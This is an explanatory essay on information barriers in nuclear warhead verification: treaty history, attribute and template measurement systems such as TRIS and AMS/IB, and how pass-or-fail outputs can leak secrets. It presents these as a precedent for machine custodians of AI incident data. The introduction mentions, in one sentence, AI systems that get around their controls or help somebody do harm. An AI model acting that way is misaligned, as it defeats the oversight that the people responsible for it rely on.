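# Information barriers in nuclear warhead verification as a precedent for machine custodians of AI incident data

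## Checking a warhead without learning its design

An information barrier is hardware, software and procedures that together process secret measurements of an object and release only an agreed, non-secret result. Laboratories in the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Norway and China have built such systems for nuclear warheads or their parts. Typically a radiation detector measures a closed container, a computer inside a sealed box analyses the reading without showing it to anyone, and a light turns green for a pass or red for a fail. The host owns the secret object and controls the site, for example Russia presenting one of its warheads at a Russian plant. The inspector must check the host's declaration, for example an American team visiting that plant. Many papers call the inspector the "monitoring party".

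A similar device, called a machine custodian, might protect other secrets. It would receive them from one or more rivals and release only what they have agreed to release. Companies and states that develop artificial intelligence (AI) hold records of incidents in which a system failed, got around its controls or helped somebody do harm. Rivals could learn from each other's records, but a full record may expose what an unreleased system can do or how to repeat the harm. People concerned with AI incidents look at the history of warhead inspection because few fields have worked as long on a machine that two parties who distrust each other must both rely on.

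### Why treaties counted missiles and bombers

The United States and Russia have limited their nuclear forces mainly by limiting the vehicles that carry the weapons. Missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers are large and hard to hide. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser, 2014) explains that negotiators therefore counted warheads indirectly, by attributing an agreed number to each vehicle.

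The last of these agreements was the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, with each bomber counted as one warhead whatever its load. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner marked every missile and bomber with a permanent unique identifier, which inspectors had the right to read. The treaty allowed 18 inspection visits a year, and on some of them inspectors also counted the reentry vehicles (the cones that hold the warheads) on a chosen missile, though the host could keep the cones covered.

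Radiation detectors had a narrow role in these inspections. Inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, according to Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory that designed the equipment. A reading no higher than the natural background reveals nothing about a warhead's design.

Counting delivery vehicles doesn't work once a treaty covers warheads that are not on them, such as spares in bunkers and short-range "tactical" weapons in storage. Yan and Glaser expected that future treaties might limit all warheads, and that inspectors would then have to examine individual warheads in storage and on their way to dismantlement. Dismantlement requires further checks, which Margaret Beckett, then British foreign secretary, described in a 2007 speech that *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach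 and colleagues, 2012) takes as a starting point. The inspector has to confirm that the object presented as a warhead is one, because a host that could pass off a dummy would get credit for disarming and keep the weapon. The inspector then has to confirm that the parts left at the end came from that object and do not go into new weapons.

Jerome Wiesner, science adviser to President Kennedy, argued in 1961 that verification becomes more important as two sides approach zero weapons, because a few hidden ones then matter more. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010), in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, accept this reasoning but point out that practice has not followed it. Stockpiles fell throughout the period, yet the 1991 START treaty had elaborate verification provisions, its 2002 successor had none, and New START brought strict ones back.

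### Why inspectors cannot simply look

The obvious check is to let inspectors watch technicians take a warhead apart. The United States tried versions of this on itself in 1967, in an exercise called Field Test 34. Officials sent inspection teams of different sizes, with different levels of access, through four American weapons plants and showed them 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. Teams with the least access judged fewer than half of the weapons correctly, no better than guessing, while those with the most access got about 80 per cent right. Team size made little difference. The inspectors did much worse with the material that came out of dismantlement. The organisers cheated on 80 samples of plutonium and uranium, and the inspectors caught at most three. As Anderson and colleagues recount, the final report concluded that high certainty requires a high level of access, which conflicts with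 protecting classified information.

That conflict has two sources. First, every nuclear-armed state keeps its designs secret for its own security, from other states and, with more urgency since the attacks of September 2001, from terrorists. Second, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and treats all other members as non-nuclear. Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear state to make them. Article II forbids the non-nuclear states to receive nuclear weapons or seek help in making them.

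Neither article mentions inspectors, and governments read them differently. The common reading is that inspectors must not pass on anything they learn about a warhead's design. Britain and some other states take the stricter view that an inspection must not reveal design information even to the inspectors. On that view, a British official who let a Norwegian inspector see inside a British warhead would breach the treaty. The ban on assistance matters less between the United States and Russia because both are nuclear-weapon states, and national secrecy is the main constraint on what they can reveal to each other.

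The parties could instead share the secrets under a legal agreement. A 1997 study for the US Department of Energy concluded that reasonable confidence in dismantlement would probably require them to exchange some classified nuclear data. The British programme considered giving "privileged inspectors" access to secrets, but rejected the idea as incompatible with national security. It also objected that the world would hardly believe a process run only by insiders from the five nuclear-weapon states, and that there might be no acceptable source of privileged inspectors from anywhere else. So the British assumed from the start that the inspector would learn nothing classified. They knew that this study and another American one had pointed the other way, but thought verification technology had improved considerably since then. If adequate verification proved impossible on those terms, officials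 could still recommend to ministers that some information be released.

### What radiation gives away

Plutonium and uranium atoms emit gamma rays, a very energetic form of light, and in some cases neutrons as they decay. Many of these pass through the casing of a weapon and the wall of a container. Each isotope (a variant of an element, such as uranium-235) emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies. A germanium detector measures the energy of each ray that strikes it, and a plot called a spectrum shows how many rays arrived at each energy. The peaks in the spectrum identify the isotopes, and their relative sizes give the proportions of the isotopes, so a detector can distinguish plutonium suited to weapons from other plutonium.

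Weapons plutonium contains plutonium-240 as an impurity, which splits spontaneously and releases several neutrons at once. An instrument can estimate the mass of the plutonium from how often these clusters of neutrons arrive and the isotopic proportions measured from the gamma rays. Uranium-235 is harder to measure because its gamma rays are weak and the surrounding metal readily absorbs them, so some instruments direct radiation at the object from outside and measure the response.

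An inspector needs only a few peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum to tell whether a container holds plutonium. The full spectrum also reveals the exact isotopic mix, which the host may regard as secret. Metal weakens low-energy rays more than high-energy ones, so the relative heights of the peaks partly reveal what lies between the plutonium and the detector. Readings from several positions could also reveal something about how the parts are arranged.

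How much a physicist could learn is less certain, and the best-known test is ambiguous. In July 1989 an American team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up a germanium detector aboard the cruiser *Slava* at Yalta, about 70 centimetres from the centre of what its Soviet hosts presented as a warhead. The team ran the detector for about 20 minutes and kept the whole spectrum. It showed uranium-235, plutonium-239 and traces of uranium-232, from which the team could tell that the uranium had once been reactor fuel. A Soviet helicopter separately detected neutrons from the ship at distances of up to 100 to 150 metres. Anderson and colleagues judge that no sensitive design information came out, possibly because the Americans had only one reading, and they mention suggestions that the object was not a warhead at all. A host cannot know in advance what another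 country's experts will find in its data, and later programmes put the spectrum behind an information barrier.

### Two parties checking one machine

The barrier addresses the host's concern that an inspection will reveal the warhead's design. But the inspector cannot see what turned on the green light, so the light alone proves little. Both parties therefore examine the equipment, the host to check that it does not leak design information and the inspector to check that the light is reliable.

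Certification is how the host assures itself that the equipment will not leak secrets. The host's engineers might search the circuit boards for a memory chip that could carry a spectrum out of the building. They are worried about side channels, which are unintended paths by which secret data leaves the machine. For example, working electronics give off faint electromagnetic signals, and a listener nearby might reconstruct data from them. An American design from 2000 put the electronics inside grounded metal enclosures to block such signals.

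Authentication is how inspectors assure themselves that the displayed result reflects the true state of the object. They might run the machine on an unclassified piece of plutonium whose composition they know and check whether the light shows the correct result. Above all, they look for a hidden switch, a concealed feature that lets one party change the machine's result, such as a chip that turns the light green whenever it receives a certain radio signal. British writers, including Anderson and colleagues, also use "authentication" for a different task, checking the warhead itself.

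A machine that worked properly last month is of little use if someone has had unsupervised access to it since. Chain of custody means keeping an object or piece of equipment under unbroken control, using seals, cameras or people on site. An inspector might seal a warhead container at a military depot and examine the same seal when the container reaches the dismantlement plant. Dismantlement can take months and the material may then wait years in storage, too long for anyone to stand guard over each item, so inspectors rely mostly on tags and seals.

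The two examinations interfere with each other. The British programme assumes that the host will supply the equipment, because anything that goes near explosives and nuclear material has to meet the host's safety rules. The inspector then has to trust a machine built by the party being inspected. Neither side wants the other to be the last to handle it.

### From CIVET to the multinational partnerships

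The main steps in the development of information barriers were these:

- 1988: Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York proposed CIVET, short for Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology. The idea was an instrument that could take in sensitive information about a warhead and still keep it confidential when two states used it together. CIVET recorded gamma rays with a high-resolution detector and compared the result with a template, the stored signature of a reference object. In the 1990s the US Departments of Energy and Defense put it through field trials, and exercises followed on warheads and warhead components. Between 1999 and 2001 Sandia adapted it into a successor, the Trusted Radiation Identification System. The phrase "information barrier" is younger than the machine; an American working group took it as its name in January 1999.

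- 1996–2002: Hans Blix, director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), launched the Trilateral Initiative with the United States and Russia. The agency wanted to verify that material surplus to defence needs would not return to weapons, but its ordinary measurements would have revealed classified facts about that material. The three parties settled on a machine that would show inspectors a pass or a fail on agreed properties, or attributes. After nearly 200 meetings they closed the initiative in September 2002. The American and Russian governments called it a success, but the IAEA never put the system to use in an inspection.

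- 2007: Norway joined Britain in the UK–Norway Initiative. A nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state had never before done such work together, as Cliff and colleagues' report notes. It also put the strict reading of the NPT to a practical test, since the Norwegians could not lawfully learn what the British knew.

- From 2014: the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, began the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which brought nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states into common working groups. At about the same time Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed a smaller group known as the Quad.

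Published work on information barriers is largely American. NTI's reading list *Information Protection & Information Barriers* consists mostly of papers from Los Alamos and other US government laboratories, some with Russian co-authors. The published work covers prototypes, exercises and demonstrations, and no arms-control treaty has yet required an information barrier.

### Arms control at the end of 2026

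New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing binding replaced it. Its inspections had already stopped. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russia had suspended the treaty's verification provisions and tied arms control to the war in Ukraine. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits informally for another year. The United States never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026), and President Trump instead called for a new, modernised treaty. Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Moscow would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

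On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no deadline or negotiating format, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Some older arrangements between Washington and Moscow survive, including advance notice of missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three countries might one day voluntarily observe New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

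The day after New START lapsed, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the treaty had left out tactical weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. He said a future agreement should cover all Russian nuclear weapons. Many of those weapons are in storage, away from any missile or aircraft, so inspectors would have to check the warheads themselves to verify a limit on them.

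## Deciding what the machine may report: attributes or a template

Before anyone builds an information barrier, the two parties have to agree what its green light will mean. American laboratories have worked on two approaches. The machine can test agreed attributes against thresholds, such as whether a container holds more than a set mass of plutonium, or it can compare the object with a template recorded from a reference object. An attribute test shows the inspector that the object has the agreed properties, while a template match shows only that it resembles the reference object, not what either contains.

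According to Bukharin's *Russian and US technology development*, templates were the leading candidates for checking warhead dismantlement until 1999. American work then moved largely to attributes. Bukharin presumes that one cause was urgency. Russia was going to store plutonium from weapons at a new facility at Mayak, and the two governments needed an agreed way to confirm its origin. American experts also disagreed about how to create the first template and how to keep it safe.

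### How a threshold hides a number

In an attribute system, the computer behind the barrier calculates a number that the host regards as secret, such as the mass of plutonium in the container. It then compares that number with a threshold known to both parties and sends only the outcome to the display. MacArthur explains in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that the outcome is unclassified even though the measurement is classified. If the threshold is 500 grams, objects containing 600 grams and 2,000 grams of plutonium turn on the same green light.

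Bukharin says a useful attribute must be relevant, measurable and acceptable to all parties. These requirements are hard to meet together. The inspector would like a threshold just below the true value, because fewer other objects would then pass. The host would like a much lower one, because a threshold that close would almost reveal the true value.

### What each programme tested

The Trilateral Initiative settled on three attributes, which Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, set out:

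- the object contains plutonium;
- its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which marks it as weapons-grade;
- its mass of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold.

The three parties had not fixed the mass threshold by 2001, and expected it to differ from one inventory to another.

A later American system added three more attributes. On 16 August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos used it to measure a weapon pit, the plutonium core of a warhead, in front of a Russian delegation. The abstract of *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* lists all six attributes, and Bukharin gives their thresholds.

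| Attribute | Condition for a pass | What the machine used |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks at least five standard deviations above background | Gamma rays |
| Isotopic ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | Gamma rays |
| Mass | More than 500 grams of plutonium | Neutrons, combined with the isotopic ratio |
| Absence of oxide | Less than 10 per cent plutonium oxide | Gamma rays and neutrons |
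| Age | Last purified before 1 January 1997 | Gamma rays |
| Symmetry | Each of eight groups of neutron detectors within 15 per cent of their average | Neutrons |

Pits are made of metal, so oxide suggests plutonium from another source. The machine reported oxide only if it found both a gamma-ray peak from oxygen near 871 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and an excess of the neutrons that oxygen produces in plutonium. It did not measure the percentage of oxide directly. The age test relies on the decay of plutonium-241 into americium-241, which builds up after the plutonium is last purified. A cut-off date in the past prevents a host from presenting newly made plutonium as an old weapon.

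The 500-gram figure revealed nothing new, because the fact that every American pit containing plutonium has at least that much is unclassified. Most of the other choices have no public explanation. In *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) found little published on why the programmes chose these attributes, and suggest that designers may have picked what they could measure through unknown layers of shielding.

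Two more American systems followed. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) dates the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System to 2005–2008. Its successor, the Third Generation system, kept the Trilateral Initiative's three attributes and dropped age, oxide and symmetry. According to Göttsche and Kirchner, it added the presence and mass of uranium-235, the enrichment of the uranium, and the mass of high explosive.

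Attributes for uranium took longer to develop. In 2001 nobody had a usable attribute for highly enriched uranium that relied only on the weak radiation the object gives off. Researchers proposed looking instead for uranium-232, a contaminant whose decay products emit very penetrating gamma rays. American weapons uranium contains traces of it because the enrichment plants also processed uranium from used reactor fuel. Bukharin warns that the same may not be true in Russia, where centrifuge plants produced much of the material, some of it possibly from uncontaminated natural uranium. A genuine Russian component could then fail the test. In 2014 Göttsche and Kirchner still judged the measurement of uranium's enrichment and mass to be at an early stage.

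### Why thresholds end up low

Even an honest host and a willing inspector may have to accept a loose mass threshold, because the instruments often read low. Plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays. About 2.4 millimetres of the metal stops half of those at 600 keV, so a detector outside picks up mainly radiation from near the surface. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System estimated mass from gamma rays alone and gave only a minimum. It estimated 290 grams for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239. The threshold would have to be below 290 grams for that ball to pass, and a thin sheet of about 300 grams, which absorbs much less of its own radiation, might then pass too. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, acknowledges that the threshold might have to be considerably lower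 than the actual mass.

Counting neutrons works better because they escape from the metal more easily, but the storage container still affects the count. Göttsche and Kirchner simulated a two-kilogram plutonium sphere in a standard American container and found that the container raised the neutron count by 33 per cent, mostly because its lining slowed the neutrons to speeds at which the detector caught more of them. An inspector who is not allowed to know what is in the container or around the plutonium cannot easily correct for this. Calibration is also difficult, as Langner and colleagues describe. Engineers normally calibrate an instrument on samples like those it will measure, but here every such sample is secret, so the inspector can check the machine only on unclassified pieces that may be quite unlike a pit.

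### How TRIS records and compares a template

A template system only has to check whether an object's radiation pattern matches one recorded earlier, without working out the object's mass or anything else about it. The pattern depends on the amount, shape and type of nuclear material and on the other materials around it, so each type of warhead component has its own pattern.

The best-documented example is Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) describe in detail in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*. Its measurement method comes from equipment used at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Technicians there had used the equipment since 1994 to confirm which pit was in which container, and as the plant's own staff they could see the data. TRIS added an information barrier.

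The detector is a crystal of sodium iodide five centimetres across. It separates energies much less sharply than germanium does, blurring neighbouring peaks together, so the machine never collects some of the detail a host would want to protect. The readings go to a welded stainless-steel case containing two identical computers, one on each side of a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" computer runs a small keypad and a four-line display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate, and during a measurement only whole-number codes pass between them. The black computer looks up and displays a fixed message for each code it receives. Larger pieces of data cross the plate three times, to check the software and to transfer a cryptographic key, all before the red computer has read anything secret.

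To make a template, the operators put a tungsten shield in front of the detector and measure the background radiation. The red computer calibrates itself on two peaks from a weak thorium source built into the detector. The operators then measure the reference object, and the computer sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy groups, subtracts the background and saves the 17 totals with their uncertainties. Some later papers give 16 groups, apparently because Seager's 2007 table combines two of them.

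The comparison treats some groups more strictly than others. It has to tolerate slight differences between objects of the same type, for example in age and in the exact mix of isotopes. Seager's table leaves out two groups, one because it is too sensitive to small calibration errors and the other because its main source varies between batches of plutonium. The table allows a 30 per cent variation around the main uranium-232 peak, which differs from batch to batch, but only 1 per cent around the uranium-235 peak.

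When an inspector later brings a new object to the machine, the red computer calculates

χ² = (1/n) × Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where Mᵢ is the new reading in energy group i, Tᵢ is the template's value for that group, σᵢ is the combined uncertainty and n is, roughly, the number of groups compared. A result below 4 confirms the object, and anything higher does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the template has 10,000 counts in one group and σ is 173. A new reading of 10,500 contributes (500/173)², or about 8.3. If the 13 other groups each contribute 1, the average is about 1.5 and the object passes. If all 14 groups are off by as much, the average is 8.3 and it fails. One odd reading is therefore not enough to reject an object, but a difference across the whole spectrum is.

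Sandia has continued to develop the design. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to the 2001 machine and to a second version that Sandia completed in 2011. The new machine still compares gamma-ray templates and divides the work between a red and a black side.

### Storing the secret between inspections

An attribute system can erase all its data when it is switched off. A template has to be stored until the next inspection, perhaps for years, and it is a compact record of the radiation a warhead emits. The host fears that somebody will steal or read it, and the inspector fears that the host will replace it with the signature of a dummy.

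TRIS stores the template on a memory chip in a steel can 16 millimetres across, which plugs into the red side. A digital signature protects the template against replacement. The signature is a number that a computer calculates from a file using a private key. Anybody with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed, but cannot sign a different one. In TRIS, the red computer derives the private key from two random numbers, one supplied by the host and one by the inspector, so neither party can work out the key from its own number alone. The key disappears when the power goes off. When the chip comes back for a later inspection, the red computer checks the signature before using the template.

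The signature protects the inspector against a swapped template but does not protect the host against theft of the spectral information. Hamel (2019) points out in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* that any machine that captures this information carries some risk of losing it, even behind an information barrier. Hamel examined whether measuring the warhead together with a mixture of radioactive sources and other materials could produce a combined spectrum that is not secret but can still be used to confirm the object.

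*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes a punched card instead of an electronic chip. The template has 12 energy groups, and the host punches the 12 totals into the card along with extra digits of its own choosing. At the first inspection the machine reads the card and displays its hash, a number calculated so that nobody can feasibly recover the data from it or find other data that give the same number. The inspector writes down the hash and checks that it is the same at every later inspection. The extra digits prevent the inspector from finding the totals by trying plausible sets on a computer until one produces the right hash.

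The card also lets the host reveal a small part of the template. A mask laid over the card can leave some of the holes visible, for example those showing that certain groups contain fewer than 4,096 counts. TRIS cannot do this because it signs the template as a single file. It is an open question whether any nuclear-armed state would agree to reveal even that much, and Glaser and colleagues do not try to answer it.

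### How the two methods compare

Template systems are faster than attribute systems. Bukharin reports that Sandia's earlier system recorded an object in a few seconds as it moved past the detector, and the punched-card prototype takes two to three minutes. Attribute systems have to separate the overlapping peaks of plutonium-239, plutonium-240 and americium-241, which requires a germanium detector and many more counts. Göttsche and Kirchner report that measuring a bare plutonium sample took about 33 minutes, and measuring the same sample inside a storage container, with the detector further away, took three hours and 20 minutes. The sample weighed only 12.5 grams, and a pit gives off far more radiation, so these times probably exaggerate the gap.

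Templates can also distinguish one type of warhead from another, which the six attributes in the Los Alamos demonstration cannot do, because any intact plutonium pit should have all six. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, reports that three template systems tested at Pantex clearly distinguished different types of weapons and components, though they could hardly tell apart individual items of the same type. Distinguishing types matters for a treaty that limits particular weapons. A host who had promised to dismantle a modern warhead could present the pit of an obsolete one, and an attribute system would pass it.

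Attributes are also easier to imitate, because both parties know the thresholds. A symmetrical 600-gram piece of old weapons-grade plutonium metal would meet all six conditions of the Los Alamos demonstration, whether or not it had ever been part of a weapon. Philippe and colleagues, in the workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (INMM, 2014), call attributes a "rigid framework where cheating may become easier" and add that they inherently reveal something about the design. They were proposing their own template method, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of attributes, but the 600-gram example follows directly from the published thresholds.

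To deceive a template system, a host has to reproduce an entire pattern, and it isn't told how closely the machine examines each part unless the parties have agreed to share those tolerances. But low-resolution gamma rays are only one kind of evidence, and a different arrangement of materials might produce a similar pattern. Glaser and colleagues accept that such detectors can be defeated, though they say doing so is harder than it looks. They suggest using the quick template check on every item and more demanding measurements on a random selection.

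Templates have practical drawbacks too. A template applies to one type of object in one configuration, and Tewell warns that the parties must understand and control the conditions of measurement. Moving the same warhead to a thicker container could change the reading enough that it no longer matches the template. Setting the tolerance for a match also requires measuring many objects, some of the same type and some not, and only the host has those objects.

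Despite their weaknesses, attributes remained the preferred method for years. The main reason, according to *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012), is that the parties do not need a classified reference object. Bukharin recommended developing both methods, with attributes for stored plutonium in the short term and templates later for the dismantlement of whole warheads.

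### Finding a genuine first warhead

A template proves only that later objects match the first one. If the host presents a dummy as the reference, every identical dummy will pass afterwards and every real warhead will fail. This is the initialisation problem, the difficulty of knowing that the reference object is what the host says it is. Better electronics cannot solve it, because even a machine that works perfectly will record the dummy as the template.

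One proposed solution relies on the fact that a state that depends on its missiles for deterrence has good reason to keep real warheads on them. In 1991 the paper *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* considered letting inspectors choose warheads at random where they were deployed, seal them in containers and follow them to the dismantlement plant. To defeat this scheme, the host would have to deploy many fakes. But tagging every warhead would be tedious, and a host could still replace 10 or 20 per cent of them with decoys. The paper's preferred method was to pick a small random sample, record its radiation "fingerprint" and compare all later warheads with that fingerprint.

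Comparing several randomly picked warheads makes it less likely that a fake becomes the reference. If one deployed warhead in ten is a fake, a single random pick has a 10 per cent chance of choosing one. To raise that to an even chance, the host would have to disarm half its missiles by fitting them with fakes. If the inspector instead picks five warheads and requires them to match each other, the chance that all five are fakes is one in 100,000. There is a 41 per cent chance that the five include at least one fake, but unless all five are fakes, the inspector will probably see a mismatch. Once the inspector has a genuine reference, decoys that come to the plant later should each fail the comparison.

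Later writers keep this idea. Glaser and colleagues suggest in their punched-card paper that the inspector might choose the reference "directly from the front section of a ballistic missile", and Tewell lists a measurement as the warhead comes off its delivery vehicle. New START inspectors already chose a missile and counted the covered objects on it, so the access would not be entirely new. The parties would have to keep an unbroken chain of custody from the missile to the detector, or the host could swap the warhead on the way.

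Short-range weapons stored in bunkers are a harder case because nobody can select one from a deployed missile. For these, the parties could instead use Tewell's other suggestion and test the reference object for attributes before recording its template. The template would then ensure that later objects match the reference, but the reference would be only as trustworthy as the attribute test, so a 600-gram piece of plutonium that could pass the test could also become the reference.

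### How yes-or-no answers add up

A series of pass-or-fail results can reveal a great deal, even if each one reveals very little. In an invented example, a secret quantity is 437 units, and an inspector knows only that it lies between 0 and 1,280. If the inspector may move the threshold before each measurement, the best strategy is to set it in the middle of the remaining range.

| Measurement | Threshold | Result | Remaining range |
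|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | Fail | 0–640 |
| 2 | 320 | Pass | 320–640 |
| 3 | 480 | Fail | 320–480 |
| 4 | 400 | Pass | 400–480 |
| 5 | 440 | Fail | 400–440 |
| 6 | 420 | Pass | 420–440 |
| 7 | 430 | Pass | 430–440 |

After seven answers the inspector has narrowed the value to a range of ten units, 1/128 of the original. Each answer halves the range, so ten would narrow it to 1/1,024, although in practice measurement error limits how far this can go. The inspector learns this even though the machine works as designed and never displays the secret. The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds before the first inspection and prevent anyone from changing them at the keypad. In the design for the Trilateral Initiative, the operator could only press simple switches that selected a type of measurement, and the software was on chips that nobody could rewrite.

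Even with a fixed threshold, an inspector who can repeat the test as often as he likes may be able to estimate the true value. Suppose the threshold is 500 units, the true value is 520 and the machine's random error has a standard deviation of 20. About 84 per cent of measurements will then produce a pass. An inspector who knows the size of the error, perhaps from tests on unclassified samples, can use that proportion after a hundred runs to estimate that the value is close to 520. If the true value were 900, every run would produce a pass and repeating the test would reveal almost nothing more. A low threshold therefore protects the host against repeated tests too, but it lets more false objects through. If the threshold is closer to the true value, the parties also need to agree on the number of measurements and on what happens after a fail.

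Thresholds that differ between inventories need similar care. If the host presents the same type of component at two sites with different mass thresholds, the inspector gets two answers about that component's mass. The number of lights also matters, because a machine that displays six attributes separately can give six yes-or-no answers per measurement, while one that shows only a combined result gives one.

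Templates can leak in the same way. An inspector who could place objects he chose in front of the detector, or adjust the tolerance, could learn what the secret signature looks like from the pattern of passes and fails. The measurement time can also reveal information. The punched-card system stops after a fixed number of gamma rays, so a more radioactive object finishes sooner, and an inspector with a stopwatch could tell how strongly it radiates. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the machine wait until an agreed time has passed before displaying the result.

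## Building the barrier: the American and Russian systems

American scientists showed Russian officials the six-attribute machine, the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier (AMS/IB), at Los Alamos. They published its principles and circuit diagrams, so an outsider can trace a signal from the plutonium to the indicator light.

### From the detectors to the lights

The operator places the container inside a neutron counter, a polyethylene box with 36 tubes of helium gas in its four walls. Two germanium detectors, one medium-sized and one large, measure gamma rays through the walls of the box. Each detector has a mechanical iris, which, according to White, keeps the gamma rays arriving at a steady rate whatever the strength of the source.

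Shielded cables carry the raw readings to a metal cabinet that holds five small computers. MacArthur (1999), in *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier for the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration*, gives four of them separate tasks:

- One takes the readings from the medium germanium detector. It uses gamma rays near 300 keV to find the plutonium's age, and those near 600 keV to find its presence and isotopic ratio.
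- One searches the large detector's readings near 900 keV for signs of oxygen.
- One counts how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. From this it calculates the mass of plutonium-240 and looks for signs of oxide.
- One uses the neutron counter's readings to test the object's symmetry.

These four computers are not connected to each other. They send their results to the fifth, the "computational block", which holds the thresholds in read-only memory and does any calculation that needs results from more than one computer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neutron computer finds 40 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma-ray computer finds a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. Ignoring the minor isotopes, the object contains 40/0.06, or about 667 grams, of plutonium-239 and about 707 grams of plutonium altogether. That is above the 500-gram threshold, so the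 block outputs "yes" for mass.

The answer leaves the cabinet through a "data barrier" made of simple circuits with no software. Optical fibres carry the signals to the display in one direction only, so nobody can use the display to send commands back in. The circuits also let each attribute signal change only once per measurement. Otherwise, a doctored program could send out the whole spectrum by flashing a light in code. MacArthur wanted the security circuit to control when the signals could change. In the demonstration model the computational block did this instead, which was a weakness because that block was one of the computers the barrier was meant to constrain.

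The display has eight red and eight green lights. Six pairs show the attributes, and one pair shows whether the machine is open or secure. The last green light signals the end of a measurement, and the last red light signals a fault.

### What each protection guards against

Secrets could escape from such a machine through the intended output, through any other connection such as the power cable, or as radio waves, sound or light. *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) therefore recommends as few connections as possible and several layers of protection, so that a single failure releases nothing. It ranks removing a danger above controlling it with hardware or software, and ranks rules for people last, because people make mistakes over long periods.

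Someone who opened the cabinet after a measurement might find a spectrum still in a computer's memory. To prevent this, the AMS/IB stored data only in memory that loses its contents without power, and opening a door cut the power. If that was not enough, the operator could restart the computers and overwrite their memory by pressing and releasing an emergency button before opening the door. This step relied on a person following a procedure, which Whiteson and MacArthur considered the least reliable kind of protection.

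The circuit that cut the power, called the security watchdog, had to be safe even when it broke. It consisted of electrical relays, with no chips or software. The relays needed a continuous current to keep the rest of the machine running, so a broken wire or a loose plug would shut it down, just as an open door would. Each cabinet door had two switches, and either could stop the machine. The designers accepted that this made accidental shutdowns more likely.

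The machine also had an open mode, in which inspectors could watch it measure unclassified plutonium with the cabinet doors open. The danger was that somebody might put a secret object in the machine in this mode. MacArthur's 1999 design let the machine run with its doors open as long as no container pressed a switch in the measuring chamber. *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 1999) made the condition stricter by requiring a specially modified container that pressed one switch but not another. An ordinary container pressed both switches, and when the chamber was empty neither was pressed. In both cases the power stayed off until somebody closed the doors.

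Inspectors worried instead that the machine might give correct results in the open mode and false ones in the secure mode. The designers connected the watchdog to the computers only through the power supply, so the computers received no signal showing which mode the machine was in. This makes it harder to build a machine that secretly behaves differently in each mode, but doesn't rule it out, because a doctored program might identify a test sample from its radiation.

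The builders used a welded cabinet with metal spring contacts around the doors to suppress stray signals. The manufacturer rated it to reduce the power of radio waves at one gigahertz a thousandfold (30 decibels). A filter on the power supply blocked signals from leaving along the mains cable. MacArthur thought that only a measurement of the finished machine could prove the shielding worked, and that the host might still have to keep people some distance away. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) adds tests for sound and for signals on cables.

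Somebody could also alter a machine between its last test and its next use. Tamper-indicating enclosures are cases built to show whether anyone has opened them. Tolk wants the best available ones on any equipment that inspectors cannot examine again after it has measured a secret object. The AMS/IB fell short in one place because its builders could not connect the neutron counter's case to the watchdog, so they relied on rules about who could go near the counter.

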